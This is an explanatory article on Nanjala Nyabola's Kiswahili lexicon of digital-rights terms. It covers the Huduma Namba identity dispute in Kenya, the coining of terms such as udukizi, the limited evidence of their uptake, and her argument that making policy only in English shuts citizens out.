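# Nanjala Nyabola's Kiswahili Digital Rights Project and the language of technology policy

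## Why the project began: a digital identity campaign and Kenya's languages

The Kiswahili Digital Rights Project is an attempt to give speakers of Kiswahili, the East African language usually called Swahili in English, words for their digital rights. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola won funding for it from Stanford University at the end of 2020. In 2021 she brought together Kiswahili scholars from Kenya and Tanzania, who agreed on Kiswahili terms for 52 concepts such as surveillance, data privacy and algorithmic bias. Nyabola argues that people cannot organise to defend rights they do not understand, and that governments that make technology policy only in English therefore shut out most of the people they govern.

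Nyabola is an independent researcher in Nairobi who writes about technology, media and politics. Her book *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018) is about the internet's effect on Kenyan politics. According to Stanford CCSRE's profile, *Nanjala Nyabola*, she has also led research projects on digital rights and held posts at institutions including the Oxford Internet Institute.

Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology, such as privacy, data protection and free expression online. Someone who buys groceries through M-Pesa, Kenya's best-known mobile money service, may also give the shop their phone number. Whether the shop may keep that number, send advertisements to it or sell it is a question of data protection. According to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court ruling recognizes phone numbers as digital ID*, a Kenyan high court has ruled that a registered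 phone number is a personal identifier that needs protection from data breaches, and called on the government to write rules within six months.

### The Huduma Namba dispute

Kenya's digital identity campaign prompted the project. In January 2019 an amendment to the country's Registration of Persons Act took effect and created the National Integrated Identity Management System, a database of every citizen and registered foreigner. Kenyans know it as Huduma Namba, Kiswahili for "service number", after the number that each registered person would receive. The law defined biometric data to include fingerprints, iris patterns, voice waves and DNA, and also provided for GPS coordinates, according to the High Court of Kenya's later review of it in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020).

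Officials planned to register everyone aged six and over in a 30-day drive, and they threatened people who did not take part. In *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time*, the edited transcript of a discussion (Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues, 2023), Nyabola recalls that people who stayed out stood to lose access to passports, birth certificates and death certificates. Namati, a legal empowerment organisation that worked with the scheme's opponents, reported at the time that the senior official for immigration had said on television that if a passport applicant was missing from the database, the government would know that the applicant was not Kenyan.

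The threat was greatest for people who already struggled to get the ordinary identity card. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents Kenya's Nubian minority, told the court that registration officers could demand extra proof of nationality from people in marginalised areas. Because enrolment in the new system required existing state documents, anyone without a card risked being left without the number too, and losing access to health care, schooling and cash transfers. Two African human rights bodies had already found, in 2011 and 2015, that Kenya's registration practices discriminated against Nubians. The state had also wrongly registered tens of thousands of Kenyan Somalis as refugees, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the error kept them from opening bank accounts or getting driving licences. A court in Garissa ruled in favour of thousands of them only in January 2025.

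The Forum petitioned the High Court in February 2019, and the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights also filed petitions. They objected that the state was collecting sensitive data without a data protection law, and that parliament had slipped the change into an omnibus bill with dozens of unrelated amendments. The government replied that existing statutes already protected the data and that a single register would reduce waste and improve security. Its arguments appear in the High Court of Kenya's interim ruling, *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney-General & 6 others* (2019).

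That ruling came on 1 April 2019, a day before the national drive began. The judges let registration go ahead but suspended the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. They also barred the government from forcing anyone to register, setting a deadline or making registration a condition of public services, according to the text of the orders in Citizenship Rights in Africa's *Kenya* (2019). The 30-day limit and the threatened loss of services, both prominent in Nyabola's recollection, therefore had no legal force during the drive. Even so, by March 2020 the database reportedly held almost 40 million people in a country of about 50 million (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*).

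In their final judgment, on 30 January 2020, the judges declared the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates unconstitutional without specific legislation to authorise it. They allowed the rest of the scheme to proceed only after the state had enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. The petitioners lost on other points. The judges did not see discrimination against Nubians in the evidence, though they accepted that people without documents or with poor fingerprints risked exclusion. They also held that the public had had enough time to comment on the bill. Their summary of findings on participation covers dates and committee hearings but not the language in which the bill reached people.

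Between the hearing and the judgment, Kenya passed the data protection law that the petitioners had said was missing. The president signed the Data Protection Act on 8 November 2019, and it commenced on 25 November (Parliament of Kenya, *Data Protection Act*, 2019). The dispute probably sped up the Act without being its origin, though how much credit the lawsuit deserves is unclear. Nyabola (2024), in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, which misdates the Act to 2020, writes that the legal challenge "escalated" its implementation. Kenya's sports and heritage ministry, in *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, also attributed the Act's speed to concerns over Huduma Namba. But Rutenberg, in *Expert Commentary*, described the signing as the end of a process of more than a decade, and a data protection bill was already before parliament when the Forum made its case. There was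 also an economic motive, as officials told Reuters that weak safeguards had held back the technology sector (*Kenya passes data protection law crucial for tech investments*, 2019).

In *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), a judge of the High Court of Kenya quashed the rollout of Huduma Namba cards because the government had skipped the impact assessment that the new Act required. Diarra (2026) reported in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* that Huduma Namba's successor, Maisha Namba, had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026, after the High Court lifted a suspension in August 2024.

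### An English word in a Kiswahili sentence

Nyabola was dissatisfied with the digital identity campaign, even though the campaigners had won a good deal in court. In an interview with Jovanovic Padejski in *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa*, she said the advocacy had only come together because of the Nubian Rights Forum's litigation. It bothered her that the same activists kept talking to one another while everyone else was absent, in what was supposed to be one of the most connected countries in Africa. She came to think that language was a large part of the reason.

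At grassroots meetings, activists would say things like *ni muhimu sana kulinda privacy yako*, "it is very important to protect your privacy". Only *privacy*, the word that names the right, is in English, so a listener with little English learns that she has something important to protect, but not what it is. Nyabola gives a longer example in the 2024 paper, *bila sheria inayopiga marufuku surveillance itakuwa ngumu kusimamisha utumizi mbovu wa data yetu*, or "without a law that bans surveillance it will be hard to stop the misuse of our data". *Data* causes less trouble than *surveillance* because Kiswahili institutes had already adopted *data* and given it a Kiswahili pronunciation (DAH-ta), but had not adopted *surveillance*.

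Mixed speech of this kind is ordinary in Kenya, and the linguist Chege Githiora, whom Nyabola (2024) cites, regards it as a healthy reflection of the country's many languages. Nyabola, whose objection is narrower than a purist's, told Quartz that "Swanglish" supplies a word for the moment without building a lexicon, meaning a stock of words that explain and support one another. Someone who knows the Kiswahili for *secret*, *watch* and *permission* can work out a good deal about a new term made from familiar parts, but the English word *privacy* has no such parts to help them.

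It is hard to say how far the lack of vocabulary explains the public's absence. Nyabola attended the meetings, and her account of them is credible, but she offers no measure of what listeners understood. The 40 million registrations don't settle the question either, since people could have registered for fear of losing a passport, whatever vocabulary they had. Meanwhile, the Forum's paralegals were holding community meetings to explain the case without an agreed Kiswahili vocabulary. The lack of words evidently did not prevent a lawsuit or local organising, so Nyabola's claim must be that it kept both smaller than they might have been.

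### Who speaks what

Kenya has two official languages, English and Kiswahili, and Nyabola told Jovanovic Padejski that it has at least 42 indigenous ones. Children learn English at school. It is the language of government policy, official websites and most writing on digital rights, but Nyabola says fluent speakers are mostly in urban and peri-urban areas. Kiswahili is the language of mass politics and popular culture, and Kenyans use it with people from other regions or ethnic groups. Many also speak a home language such as Kikuyu and switch between all three.

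Sheng is an urban way of speaking that mixes Kiswahili, English and other languages and changes quickly. Schools discourage it, and some Kenyans associate it with disrespect or gangs. It is unclear how widely people use it. Nyabola (2024) writes that the average Kenyan is more likely to speak sheng than standard Kiswahili, the form that schools teach, but she also cites a finding that sheng ranks only sixth among the household languages of Nairobi. Both may be true if people speak sheng mostly outside the home.

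Her descriptions differ on how many Kenyans speak mainly Kiswahili, which matters more to the project. In the discussion that Magallanes Blanco and colleagues published, she says she would not call Kiswahili the primary language of most Kenyans. In the 2024 paper, she writes that Kiswahili-first and sheng-first communities make up the majority. Both statements are a practitioner's impressions and are not based on a survey. If the first is closer to the truth, a new Kiswahili term will reach many Kenyans in a second language. That would still help anyone who speaks Kiswahili better than English, though less than the phrase "their own language" suggests.

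Kiswahili has a much stronger position in Tanzania. The country has an estimated 120 indigenous languages, but Kiswahili is the language of administration and primary schooling, with English taking over at secondary level. The Institute of Kiswahili Studies (TATAKI) at the University of Dar es Salaam does research to keep the standard language current, and many technical terms for digital technology already had Kiswahili equivalents there. Kenyan institutes concentrate on training teachers and translators, so Kenyan speakers tend to take new terms from Tanzania or fall back on English. But Kenya had the court cases, while Tanzania, as Nyabola points out, had seen few major legal challenges over internet shutdowns or privacy and so had less occasion to develop the law. Because the new vocabulary and the arguments about rights were coming from different countries, the project had a good practical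 reason to recruit scholars from both.

Quartz puts the number of Kiswahili speakers at over 100 million in more than 13 African countries, while Nyabola (2024) puts it at over 140 million in eastern and southern Africa. Neither explains how the figure was calculated. Much of the difference probably comes from how speakers are defined. Most learn Kiswahili as an additional language, so the total depends on how fluent someone must be to count as a speaker. It also depends on how a count treats countries such as Zambia, Malawi and Mozambique, where Kiswahili is a language of commerce in some areas. Both figures are best taken as rough indications of scale.

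Accounts of Kiswahili's status at the African Union also differ. Nyabola told Jovanovic Padejski that it was the only indigenous African language with official status there, but in the 2024 paper she says it has been a working language since February 2022. The news report she cites for the 2022 date has "official working language" in its headline, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

### The fellowship and the choice of Kiswahili

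Nyabola had wanted to do something about the language gap for years but had not found anywhere to do it. She told the Stanford discussion that technologists and lawyers dominate work on digital rights, and she thought the problem needed social scientists, humanities scholars and artists. In December 2020 she received a grant from Stanford's Digital Civil Society programme, and she became a 2021 practitioner fellow of its Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford CCSRE lists her project as "Lingua Franca: Creating a Kiswahili Lexicon for Digital Rights". The grant let her step back from campaigning and bring in Kiswahili experts for an 18-month first phase.

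Kiswahili was an obvious place to start. By Nyabola's account, it has more speakers than any other African language. It is an official language in both Kenya and Tanzania, and it has university institutes on several continents and scholars who coin words professionally. Nyabola also mentions a dictionary of computing, the *Kiputiputi*, and a Google translation team that once worked in East Africa. Those efforts had covered computers and software, but Kiswahili still lacked terms for what a government or company may use computers to do to people.

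She also hoped that Kiswahili would help translators working in other languages. It shares much of its grammar with other Bantu languages such as Kikuyu, so a term should be easier to translate into Kikuyu from Kiswahili than from English. In the 2024 paper Nyabola extends the point to African languages generally, but the argument is weaker there because it depends on Bantu structure, which Somali, a Cushitic language, and Luo, a Nilotic one, do not share. Kenyan Somalis, who had as much to fear from Huduma Namba as anyone, could borrow the project's definitions and method, but they would have to make most of the words themselves.

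## How the Kiswahili terms were made, spread and taken up

According to *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, the scholars who made the Kiswahili terms worked from a list of 52 English terms and definitions that the project had already chosen because they kept recurring in Kenyan digital policy. Kimani Njogu, a leading Kiswahili linguist, ran the workshops online over a year with academics, journalists and specialists in online terminology. Quartz reports that the participants first defined each English term, then either adapted it to Kiswahili or made a new word.

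The team published the results as a lexicon, *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (2021), by Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, with definitions in both languages. It credits ten contributors, with Nyabola as coordinator. The team included speakers of standard Kiswahili, the Lamu, Mombasa and Zanzibar dialects, and Sheng. The Sheng speakers went through the whole list to see where Sheng already had a word, and kept the group focused on vocabulary that young people would use.

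The list covers more than the word "rights" suggests. It has entries for freedom of expression and net neutrality, for abuses such as identity theft and trolling, and for six kinds of technology that help disabled people use computers and follow broadcasts. Oddly, it has no entry for informed consent, which Nyabola had named as one of the concepts that Kiswahili lacked, or for biometric data, which was central to the Huduma Namba case. It also has no entry for "digital rights" itself. For consent, the contributors use *idhini*, an established word for permission, in their definitions.

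### Three ways of making a word

The first method is to build on a Kiswahili root. *Ulinzi data*, "data protection", uses *ulinzi*, an existing noun formed from *linda*, "to guard", so someone who has never heard the phrase can make a fair guess at its meaning.

The second is *utohozi*, which means borrowing a foreign word and adapting its sound and spelling. Nyabola jokingly defined it as "stealing" in the 2022 discussion that Magallanes Blanco and colleagues transcribed. English *algorithm* became *alogaridhimu*. Kiswahili syllables normally end in a vowel, so the scholars broke up the English consonant clusters, giving a-lo-ga-ri-dhi-mu. The *dh* is pronounced like the *th* in *algorithm*. Nyabola's reason for borrowing was that many people would already have heard the English word and would recognise the new one. *Alogaridhimu* is easier to pronounce and comes with a Kiswahili definition,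 but it has no familiar parts, a drawback she had also found with *privacy*.

The third method is to coin a word or revive a coinage that never caught on. Nyabola's example in the discussion was *nyavuti*, which she described as a Tanzanian word for "program" that few people used. The lexicon does not include it and uses the borrowed *programu* in its definitions. A better example is *mtambowavu*, for a bot, which joins the words for "machine" and "net".

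The table lists eight of the terms. Their literal meanings come mostly from Perrott's *Concise Swahili and English Dictionary*, which dates from 1965 and so shows what the parts of each term meant before anyone applied them to digital technology.

| English term | Kiswahili term | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | *akili unde* | constructed intelligence |
| Data privacy | *faragha data* | data seclusion |
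| Algorithmic bias | *upendeleo wa alogaridhimu* | favouritism of an algorithm |
| Deepfakes | *ughushi mbizi* | diving adulteration |
| Doxing (publishing someone's private details) | *ufichuzi harabu* | destructive disclosure |
| Bot | *mtambowavu* | net machine |
| Civic space | *uwandaraia* | citizens' plain |
| Data scraping (automated copying of data from websites) | *kuchunga data* | sifting data, or looking after data |

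*Unde* appears to come from *unda*, which Perrott defines as "to construct in wood". Changing the final *-a* of a verb to *-e* can give a word for the thing acted on, as when *tuma*, "to send", gives *mtume*, an apostle or person sent. *Ughushi mbizi*, the term for "deepfake", is less successful. The "deep" in "deepfake" comes from deep learning, a technique for training software, but *mbizi* means a dive. A listener will gather that something is fake but is unlikely to learn much from the reference to diving.

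Some of the terms support one another, as Nyabola had hoped. *Ufiche* (anonymity), *usimbaji fiche* (encryption) and *ufichuzi harabu* (doxing) all come from *ficha*, "to hide". The terms for misinformation and disinformation are also related. Misinformation is *taarifa potofu*, information that has gone astray, and disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose, is *taarifa potoshi*, information that leads others astray. The pair captures the difference in intent, though the two phrases are easy to confuse by ear. The scholars did not always link related terms in this way. End-to-end encryption is *ufichamishaji kamili*, "complete concealment", so a reader who has learned *usimbaji fiche* may not realise that it is a kind of encryption.

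The definitions matter as much as the words, because most readers will need them. At least one contains a translation error. The English entry on algorithmic bias gives the example of software that translates gender-neutral pronouns as masculine. The example suits Kiswahili speakers, whose pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she". But the Kiswahili version refers to *maneno yanayotaja jinsia*, "words that mention gender", which is nearly the opposite of "gender-neutral pronouns", so the example no longer illustrates the bias.

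### Udukizi, the word for surveillance

*Udukizi* is the project's best-known coinage, and accounts of its origin conflict. In the 2022 discussion, Nyabola traced the word to *kudoea*, which she translated as "to covet", as in coveting someone's information. The transcript spells it *udokezi*. Alfred Mtawali, who had worked on the lexicon, kept the spelling and the explanation when he translated the discussion into Kiswahili for *Kuundoa Ukoloni kwenye Data, Lugha Moja Moja*, by Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues (2023).

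The dictionary evidence favours a different root, *dukiza*, "to eavesdrop". Perrott lists it along with *mdukizi*, "an eavesdropper", and the dictionary site Academic.ru also connects the two words. Perrott also has *dokeza*, "to hint", so *udokezi* ought to mean something like "hinting". Kiswahili forms *mlinzi*, "a guard", and *ulinzi*, "protection", from *linda*, "to guard", and the same pattern gives *mdukizi* and *udukizi*, "eavesdropping", from *dukiza*. *Kudoea* should instead give *udoezi*, just as *tembea*, "to walk", gives *mtembezi*, "a walker". The root is therefore almost certainly *dukiza*, and *udokezi* is probably a transcription error. When Nyabola mentioned coveting, she may have been describing the idea the group had in mind rather than the grammar.

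*Udukizi*, the term for surveillance, implies disapproval because its root refers to an eavesdropper, who listens without permission. The scholars intended this. In her essay for The Nation, *What Will Be the Language of Our Digital Future?*, Nyabola writes that they wanted roots that would show surveillance "isn't a good thing". She also explains *udukizi* as watching with the intent to influence behaviour. That meaning comes from the lexicon's definition rather than the root. The definition includes influencing people among the purposes of surveillance, along with gathering information and managing or directing people.

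The Kiswahili definition describes surveillance in more hostile terms than the English one beside it. The English is neutral and lists closed-circuit television, the interception of internet traffic and "postal interception" as methods. In the Kiswahili, postal interception becomes *kuiba barua za posta*, "stealing letters from the post".

Nyabola has sometimes said that Kiswahili had no word for surveillance. That is too strong, since the Kiswahili definition of *udukizi* itself opens with *ufuatiliaji*, an ordinary word for monitoring that comes from *fuata*, "to follow". In The Nation she says more carefully that no existing word conveyed what surveillance means for digital rights. So Kiswahili lacked a critical word for surveillance, and *udukizi* supplies one. A campaigner can use it to say in one word that the government is prying, but a judge or health official who used it to discuss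 whether some monitoring is justified would already be implying that it is not. The word's sense of eavesdropping also suggests secrecy, whereas the government announced Huduma Namba on television and asked everyone to queue for it.

### Cards, classrooms and a newspaper

The project released the lexicon as a free PDF and as flashcards with the English and Kiswahili terms on each. The flashcards double as playing cards because Nyabola wanted young people to have a reason to handle them. In the 2022 discussion she said there were 54 words, two more than the lexicon contains. The number may have come from the cards, since a pack with two jokers has 54.

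The project also had a teaching manual in both languages for teachers and for students in senior secondary school and above. With support from the Canadian High Commission in Nairobi and Amnesty Kenya, it held three half-day workshops around Kenya, attended by 54 teachers and some Amnesty staff. The workshops were bilingual so that teachers would hear the terms in Kiswahili sentences as well as learn what they meant. Amnesty distributed materials in schools and took over parts of the project for its own human rights programme there. Tanzanian scholars had helped to create the terms, but the project lacked the money to hold workshops in Tanzania during this phase.

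Nyabola reports that the teachers found the workshops engaging and were frustrated at how little they had known about technology their students already dealt with. Many invited the project to their schools. The comments are encouraging, but they come from people who had chosen to attend and concern the workshop as a whole. Nobody appears to have tested whether teachers understood surveillance or data protection better afterwards, or whether the Kiswahili terms helped more than a clear explanation with English ones would have. Nyabola wrote that follow-up workshops to examine how well the method worked were still being planned.

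The Kiswahili Digital Rights Project also used fiction to spread the terms. Its page *Digital Rights Projects* announced a 2021 prize for science fiction and speculative fiction in Kiswahili, run with the Mabati-Cornell Kiswahili Prize for African Literature. Stories had to be 2,000 to 2,500 words long, and the organisers encouraged writers to use the new vocabulary. The prizes were $1,000, $500 and $250. A South African literary magazine published the winning story. The idea was sensible, since fiction can make a strange word feel normal in a way that a glossary cannot, but a single published story will not have reached many people.

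Newspapers could have done more to spread the terms. Njogu told Quartz that working with local media and the BBC's Kiswahili service was important for getting the words into everyday speech. Nyabola published an opinion piece in *Taifa Leo*, Kenya's main Kiswahili newspaper, after it emerged that political parties had registered people as members without their agreement. The headline said that the parties had broken the law on *faragha-data* and should be punished, so readers met at least one of the new terms in connection with a scandal they could recognise. The paper then stopped replying to her, although she had offered to write for free.

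Nyabola says the reasons remain unclear, but she treats the episode as a sign of a wider problem. In her account, the main Kiswahili newspapers mostly cover politics, sport and social issues rather than technology, and powerful people benefit when Kiswahili readers know less than English readers. The claim about coverage is plausible and would explain why she found it hard to get regular space. The silence is weak evidence for the claim about powerful people, because editors stop answering contributors for many reasons.

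The Index Project's *The Kiswahili Digital Rights Project* (2023) lists the work in the Play & Learning category of that year's design award. The listing is recognition for the cards, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses the words on them.

### Later documents

Njogu told Quartz that "language develops through utility", which is a demanding standard for the project. Nyabola told Jovanovic Padejski that she hoped both young people and digital rights practitioners would use the words, so practitioners' publications in Kiswahili are a fair place to look for them.

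The clearest uptake is in Mtawali's translation of the Stanford discussion, which uses *faragha data*, *ulinzi data*, *alogaridhimu* and *limbiko data*, the lexicon's term for a dataset. The translation shows that the terms work in continuous prose, but it is weak evidence of wider uptake because Mtawali helped to create them.

Paradigm Initiative, a Lagos-based digital rights organisation that reports on countries across Africa, made different choices. In its Kiswahili report on Kenya, *Ripoti ya Kenya Haki za Dijitali na Ujumuishaji 2021*, Nabenyo (2022) calls artificial intelligence *akili bandia* and surveillance *ufuatiliaji*. The word *ufuatiliaji* also appears in Paradigm Initiative's *Londa* (2023). Nabenyo uses it for the government's tracking of Covid-19 patients too, where *udukizi* would have prejudged whether the tracking was justified. The tracking had an obvious public health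 purpose but drew complaints about how officials did it.

Some of the vocabulary in these reports matches the lexicon, such as *taarifa potofu* for misinformation. This doesn't establish uptake, because both words were already in general use and a translator could easily have combined them independently. Distinctive coinages such as *udukizi* and *akili unde* are better evidence of whether the lexicon's terms were taken up. The phrase for data protection is also a small clue, since the lexicon's headword is *ulinzi data*, without a linking word, while *Londa* uses the more conventional *ulinzi wa data*.

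*Bandia* is an everyday word for something artificial or counterfeit, so *akili bandia* is easy to understand, though it can suggest that the intelligence is fake. *Akili unde* avoids that suggestion, but listeners have to recognise an uncommon form of a verb for building things out of wood. Some Kiswahili speakers use a third term, *akili mnemba*, which could confuse anyone who learned from the lexicon that *mnemba* means "virtual".

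The Paradigm reports appeared within about two years of the lexicon, so they are an early test of uptake. They also read like translations from English, and the translators may not have known of the project. Sesan and Witaba also use *ufuatiliaji* in *Ayeta*, a digital rights toolkit that began as a 2020 project of the same Stanford fellowship. That work may have preceded the lexicon, so it is weak evidence of whether people rejected *udukizi*, but it does suggest that practitioners already had a word they were content with.

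A much later example comes from KELIN, a Kenyan organisation that works on health and human rights. In June 2026, seven years after the Huduma Namba campaign, it published a guide for young people called *Jua Digital Health Rights Zako*, or "know your digital health rights". One of the guide's first sentences is *Sheria ya Kenya inalinda privacy yako*, "Kenyan law protects your privacy", which is almost exactly the kind of sentence Nyabola had set out to replace.

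KELIN also keeps "digital rights" and "consent" in English. This is weaker evidence about the lexicon's uptake than it seems, because the lexicon has no headword for either term. Kiswahili words were available, though, since the guide switches between English *rights* and Kiswahili *haki*, and between *consent* and *ruhusa*, "permission". The writers evidently thought that mixed language would suit young Kenyans better. If they were right, coining a good term is not enough to make people stop using the English one, at least in this register.

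In one case the guide and the lexicon use the same words for nearly opposite things. KELIN tells readers to ask what security is in place *kuchunga data yako*, "to look after your data". In the lexicon, *kuchunga data* means data scraping. Perrott gives both "to look after" and "to sift" for *chunga*, so the scholars had grounds for their choice, but the protective sense is also used in Kenyan politics. *Londa* records *chunga kura*, "guard the vote", among the phrases that a government commission tried to ban before the 2022 election. People who hear that a company wants *kuchunga data* may well think it wants to protect the data.

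KELIN also objects to the phrase "revenge porn" because the person in the images never agreed to their being shared. The lexicon's *ugono kisasi* translates the English phrase, including "revenge", so it has the same problem. Such problems were likely because the lexicon started from a fixed English list. A translation on a printed card stays in circulation even if English-speaking campaigners come to dislike the original term and drop it.

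These few documents can't show how often teachers or students use the vocabulary, and spoken use would leave little trace in them. They do show that practitioners outside the project were still using other words for some of its central concepts. Njogu had expected the work to be continuous, with linguists, technologists and practitioners meeting regularly to keep up with new technology, and he told Quartz that the team's resources were limited. Coinages may also not catch on, since Kiswahili scholars had earlier devised *tarakilishi* for "computer", but Chimerah and colleagues use *kompyuta* throughout the lexicon's definitions.

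### Somali, isiZulu and the bridge idea

By December 2022, according to Nyabola, people were working to repeat the project in Somali and isiZulu. Only the isiZulu version could test her idea that Kiswahili can serve as a bridge to other languages, because isiZulu is a Bantu language and Somali is not.

Even the isiZulu version would test whether Kiswahili can serve as a bridge to other languages only if the translators worked from the Kiswahili terms. If they worked from the English list, they would be borrowing the project's method and choice of concepts, which is useful but doesn't require the Kiswahili terms.

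Even between Bantu languages, ways of forming words would transfer more easily than the words themselves. Kiswahili makes abstract nouns with the prefix *u-*, and isiZulu has a matching *ubu-*, as in Kiswahili *utu* and isiZulu *ubuntu*, both "humanity". Kiswahili forms *udukizi*, "surveillance", from a verb for eavesdropping, and an isiZulu translator could form a noun the same way from an isiZulu verb. But *faragha* and *akili* came into Kiswahili from Arabic, through centuries of trade on the coast, and *alogaridhimu* came from English. A speaker of isiZulu or Kikuyu has no particular reason to find *faragha data* more familiar than *data privacy*.

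The best way to test whether the Kiswahili terms help people translate into other languages would be to give translators the same concepts, some with the Kiswahili terms and some with only the English, and then ask ordinary speakers which translations they understood. Kikuyu would be a better choice than isiZulu for this test because many Kikuyu speakers also know Kiswahili and might recognise its loanwords. How much the terms help may depend less on grammar than on how many people already speak both languages.

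## The argument that policy made in English excludes citizens

Nyabola set out the reasoning behind the lexicon in a draft essay, *Citizenship, Language and Digital Rights* (2021), and developed it in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Kenyan government is moving public services, and the rules that go with them, online.
2. It publishes its digital laws and websites in English, and campaigners mostly explain them in English too.
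3. Many Kenyans do not work comfortably in English.
4. People find it hard to contest a harm that they have no word for.
5. The power to explain the law therefore stays with the state and a minority of fluent English speakers.

Someone who relies on an official to explain what the data protection law allows will struggle to challenge that official for breaking it.

### Ngũgĩ, the Mazruis and coloniality

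Nyabola's main source is Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, the Kenyan novelist who died in May 2025. Feng (2025), in *Reclaiming Language*, recounts that pupils at Ngũgĩ's mission-run school risked a beating for speaking Gĩkũyũ, his first language. He became known for his writing in English. In 1977 the government banned a play he had co-written in Gĩkũyũ and imprisoned him without trial. He began his first Gĩkũyũ novel in his cell, writing on toilet paper. In *Decolonising the Mind* (1986), he argued that colonial rulers used language to control people, because it carries their culture and history as well as their messages.

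In her essay for The Nation, Nyabola describes a school punishment that outlasted colonial rule. If a teacher caught a pupil speaking anything but English, the pupil had to carry a wooden disc and was beaten when returning it at the end of the day. She argues that people educated in these schools went on to build institutions that reward good English.

The political scientist Ali Mazrui and the linguist Alamin Mazrui give Nyabola a reason to choose Kiswahili. They call it "preponderant", meaning it has many speakers although the people it came from do not dominate the country. They also point out that colonial rulers wanted their subjects to have a common language, and so allowed a role for an African one.

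Nyabola takes the idea of coloniality, the persistence of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule, from the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel. She argues that a state that sees its people mainly as a source of data and economic growth has little reason to tell them their rights, so its failure to translate is predictable rather than an oversight. This is the weakest part of her case. Lawyers trained in English, a small translation budget or inertia could also explain why the Act was not translated. A state that withheld Kiswahili to keep people ignorant of their rights would presumably still translate the things it wants people to use, but Nyabola's examples of English-only websites include the one for paying tax.

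Nyabola and Ngũgĩ seem to disagree about translation, probably because they are talking about different things. Ngũgĩ told Feng that translation is the best way for languages to talk to one another, while Nyabola writes in The Nation that a digital future people can join only in translation is unequal. He seems to have had in mind an exchange between equals, and she is complaining that ideas travel only from English outwards. Her complaint partly applies to the lexicon too, since it began as a list of English terms.

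### Citizens and users

In the 2021 draft, Nyabola also objects to the word "user", because a user only has a commercial relationship with a company, whereas a citizen can make claims on a state. Consumer law can address whether a platform sold political advertisements fairly, but it does little to address their effect on an election. Companies that think in terms of markets will also neglect languages whose speakers have little money, so she thinks the case for African languages online has to be mainly civic.

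Kenya's experience does not fully fit this argument. Its mobile phone companies offered menus in Kiswahili while the government's websites stayed in English, so commercial motives did more for the language than civic ones.

The word "citizen" also leaves people out. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives its rights to any "identified or identifiable natural person" and does not require proof of nationality. That matters to the Nubians and Kenyan Somalis whom Huduma Namba threatened, because they had difficulty getting the state to recognise them as citizens.

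### How many people English leaves out

In the discussion that Magallanes Blanco and colleagues published, Nyabola says that the vast majority of Kenyans do not speak English as a primary language. That is very likely true, but many people read well in a language they don't speak at home, so it doesn't show that these Kenyans can't use English. She gives no figures for her stronger claim, that fluency is mostly urban and peri-urban. In the 2021 draft, she even describes the average African as trilingual, with a European language as one of the three.

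The data analyst Nnaemeka Ohamadike makes the argument for the whole continent in *Digital technology must speak African languages* (Mail & Guardian, 2025). He writes that most African civic technology is in English or French and so excludes most citizens, who are more comfortable in languages such as Swahili, Yoruba or isiZulu. He gives no proficiency figures either.

It is plausible that most Africans do not speak English well, since many African states use French, Portuguese or Arabic instead. For the same reason, a figure for the whole continent would not help much. Not knowing English does not disadvantage a Senegalese woman when her government legislates in French. The useful figure would be the share of people who can read an official notice in the language their own state uses. A survey of which languages people speak would not measure this, because someone can do business in English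 all day without knowing what a "data processor" is.

Citizens also face barriers other than language. *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* cites a national survey in which 18.2% of Kenyans owned a personal computer, although the tax website accepted returns only from a computer. Another study that Nyabola cites found that only six in ten users could get through the site on their own, and that the site failed accessibility tests for screen readers. People without a computer have to travel to a cybercafe and pay an attendant to fill in the form. A Kiswahili version would let them check what the attendant had typed, but they would still have to pay.

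### The language of Kenyan laws

Nyabola writes that government offices should in theory translate all their documents into Kiswahili because it is an official language, but many no longer do, and the Data Protection Act has no official translation. The Act does require the regulator to bring its provisions "to the knowledge of the general public", but it does not specify a language.

Nyabola also appeals to international law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids discrimination based on language, and she reads its Article 14 as a right to take part in court in one's chosen language. The article grants a narrower right, to a free interpreter for anyone facing a criminal charge who cannot understand or speak the language of the court. It does not oblige a state to translate its statutes.

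Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has since tried two ways of reaching people who prefer Kiswahili. One is a leaflet, the *Personal Data Protection Z Card* (2024), which mixes Kiswahili and English, as in the question *Najua aje personal data yangu iko safe with data controllers na processors?* ("How do I know my personal data is safe with data controllers and processors?"). The hard words are all in English, though the leaflet gives a hospital as an example of a data controller.

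The ODPC's *Data Subjects Rights and Complaints Procedure* (2025) mostly sets Kiswahili and English side by side. It translates biometric data, which the lexicon had left out, as *alama za kimwili*, "bodily marks". It explains the right to human intervention as a right to refuse decisions made by *mashine pekee*, "a machine alone". Neither idea needed a new word, which counts against a strict reading of Nyabola's claim that people need a name for a harm before they can contest it. A clear description in everyday words can be enough, though a name is still easier to put in a headline or a petition.

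A mistake in the same leaflet makes one of the rights unintelligible. The English version gives people the right to get their data in a readable digital format. The Kiswahili version uses *umbali*, "distance", where it needs a word for "format", so the right is literally to get data at a distance that a computer can read.

A worse mistake appears in *Mwongozo Wa Ulinzi Wa Data Kwa Biashara Ndogo Na Za Kati* (2023), a guide to the Act for small businesses from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. It says that people may withdraw their consent at any time, and that this makes later processing *halali*, "lawful". A shopkeeper who relied on this sentence would wrongly think they could keep using a customer's data. It must be an error, since the guide warns elsewhere that it is an offence to go on processing someone's data after they have refused.

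Nyabola hopes that translation will move the power to explain the law from the state to citizens. These mistakes suggest that some of that power goes to translators, whose work a reader without English cannot check. An official translation reviewed by lawyers would reduce the risk.

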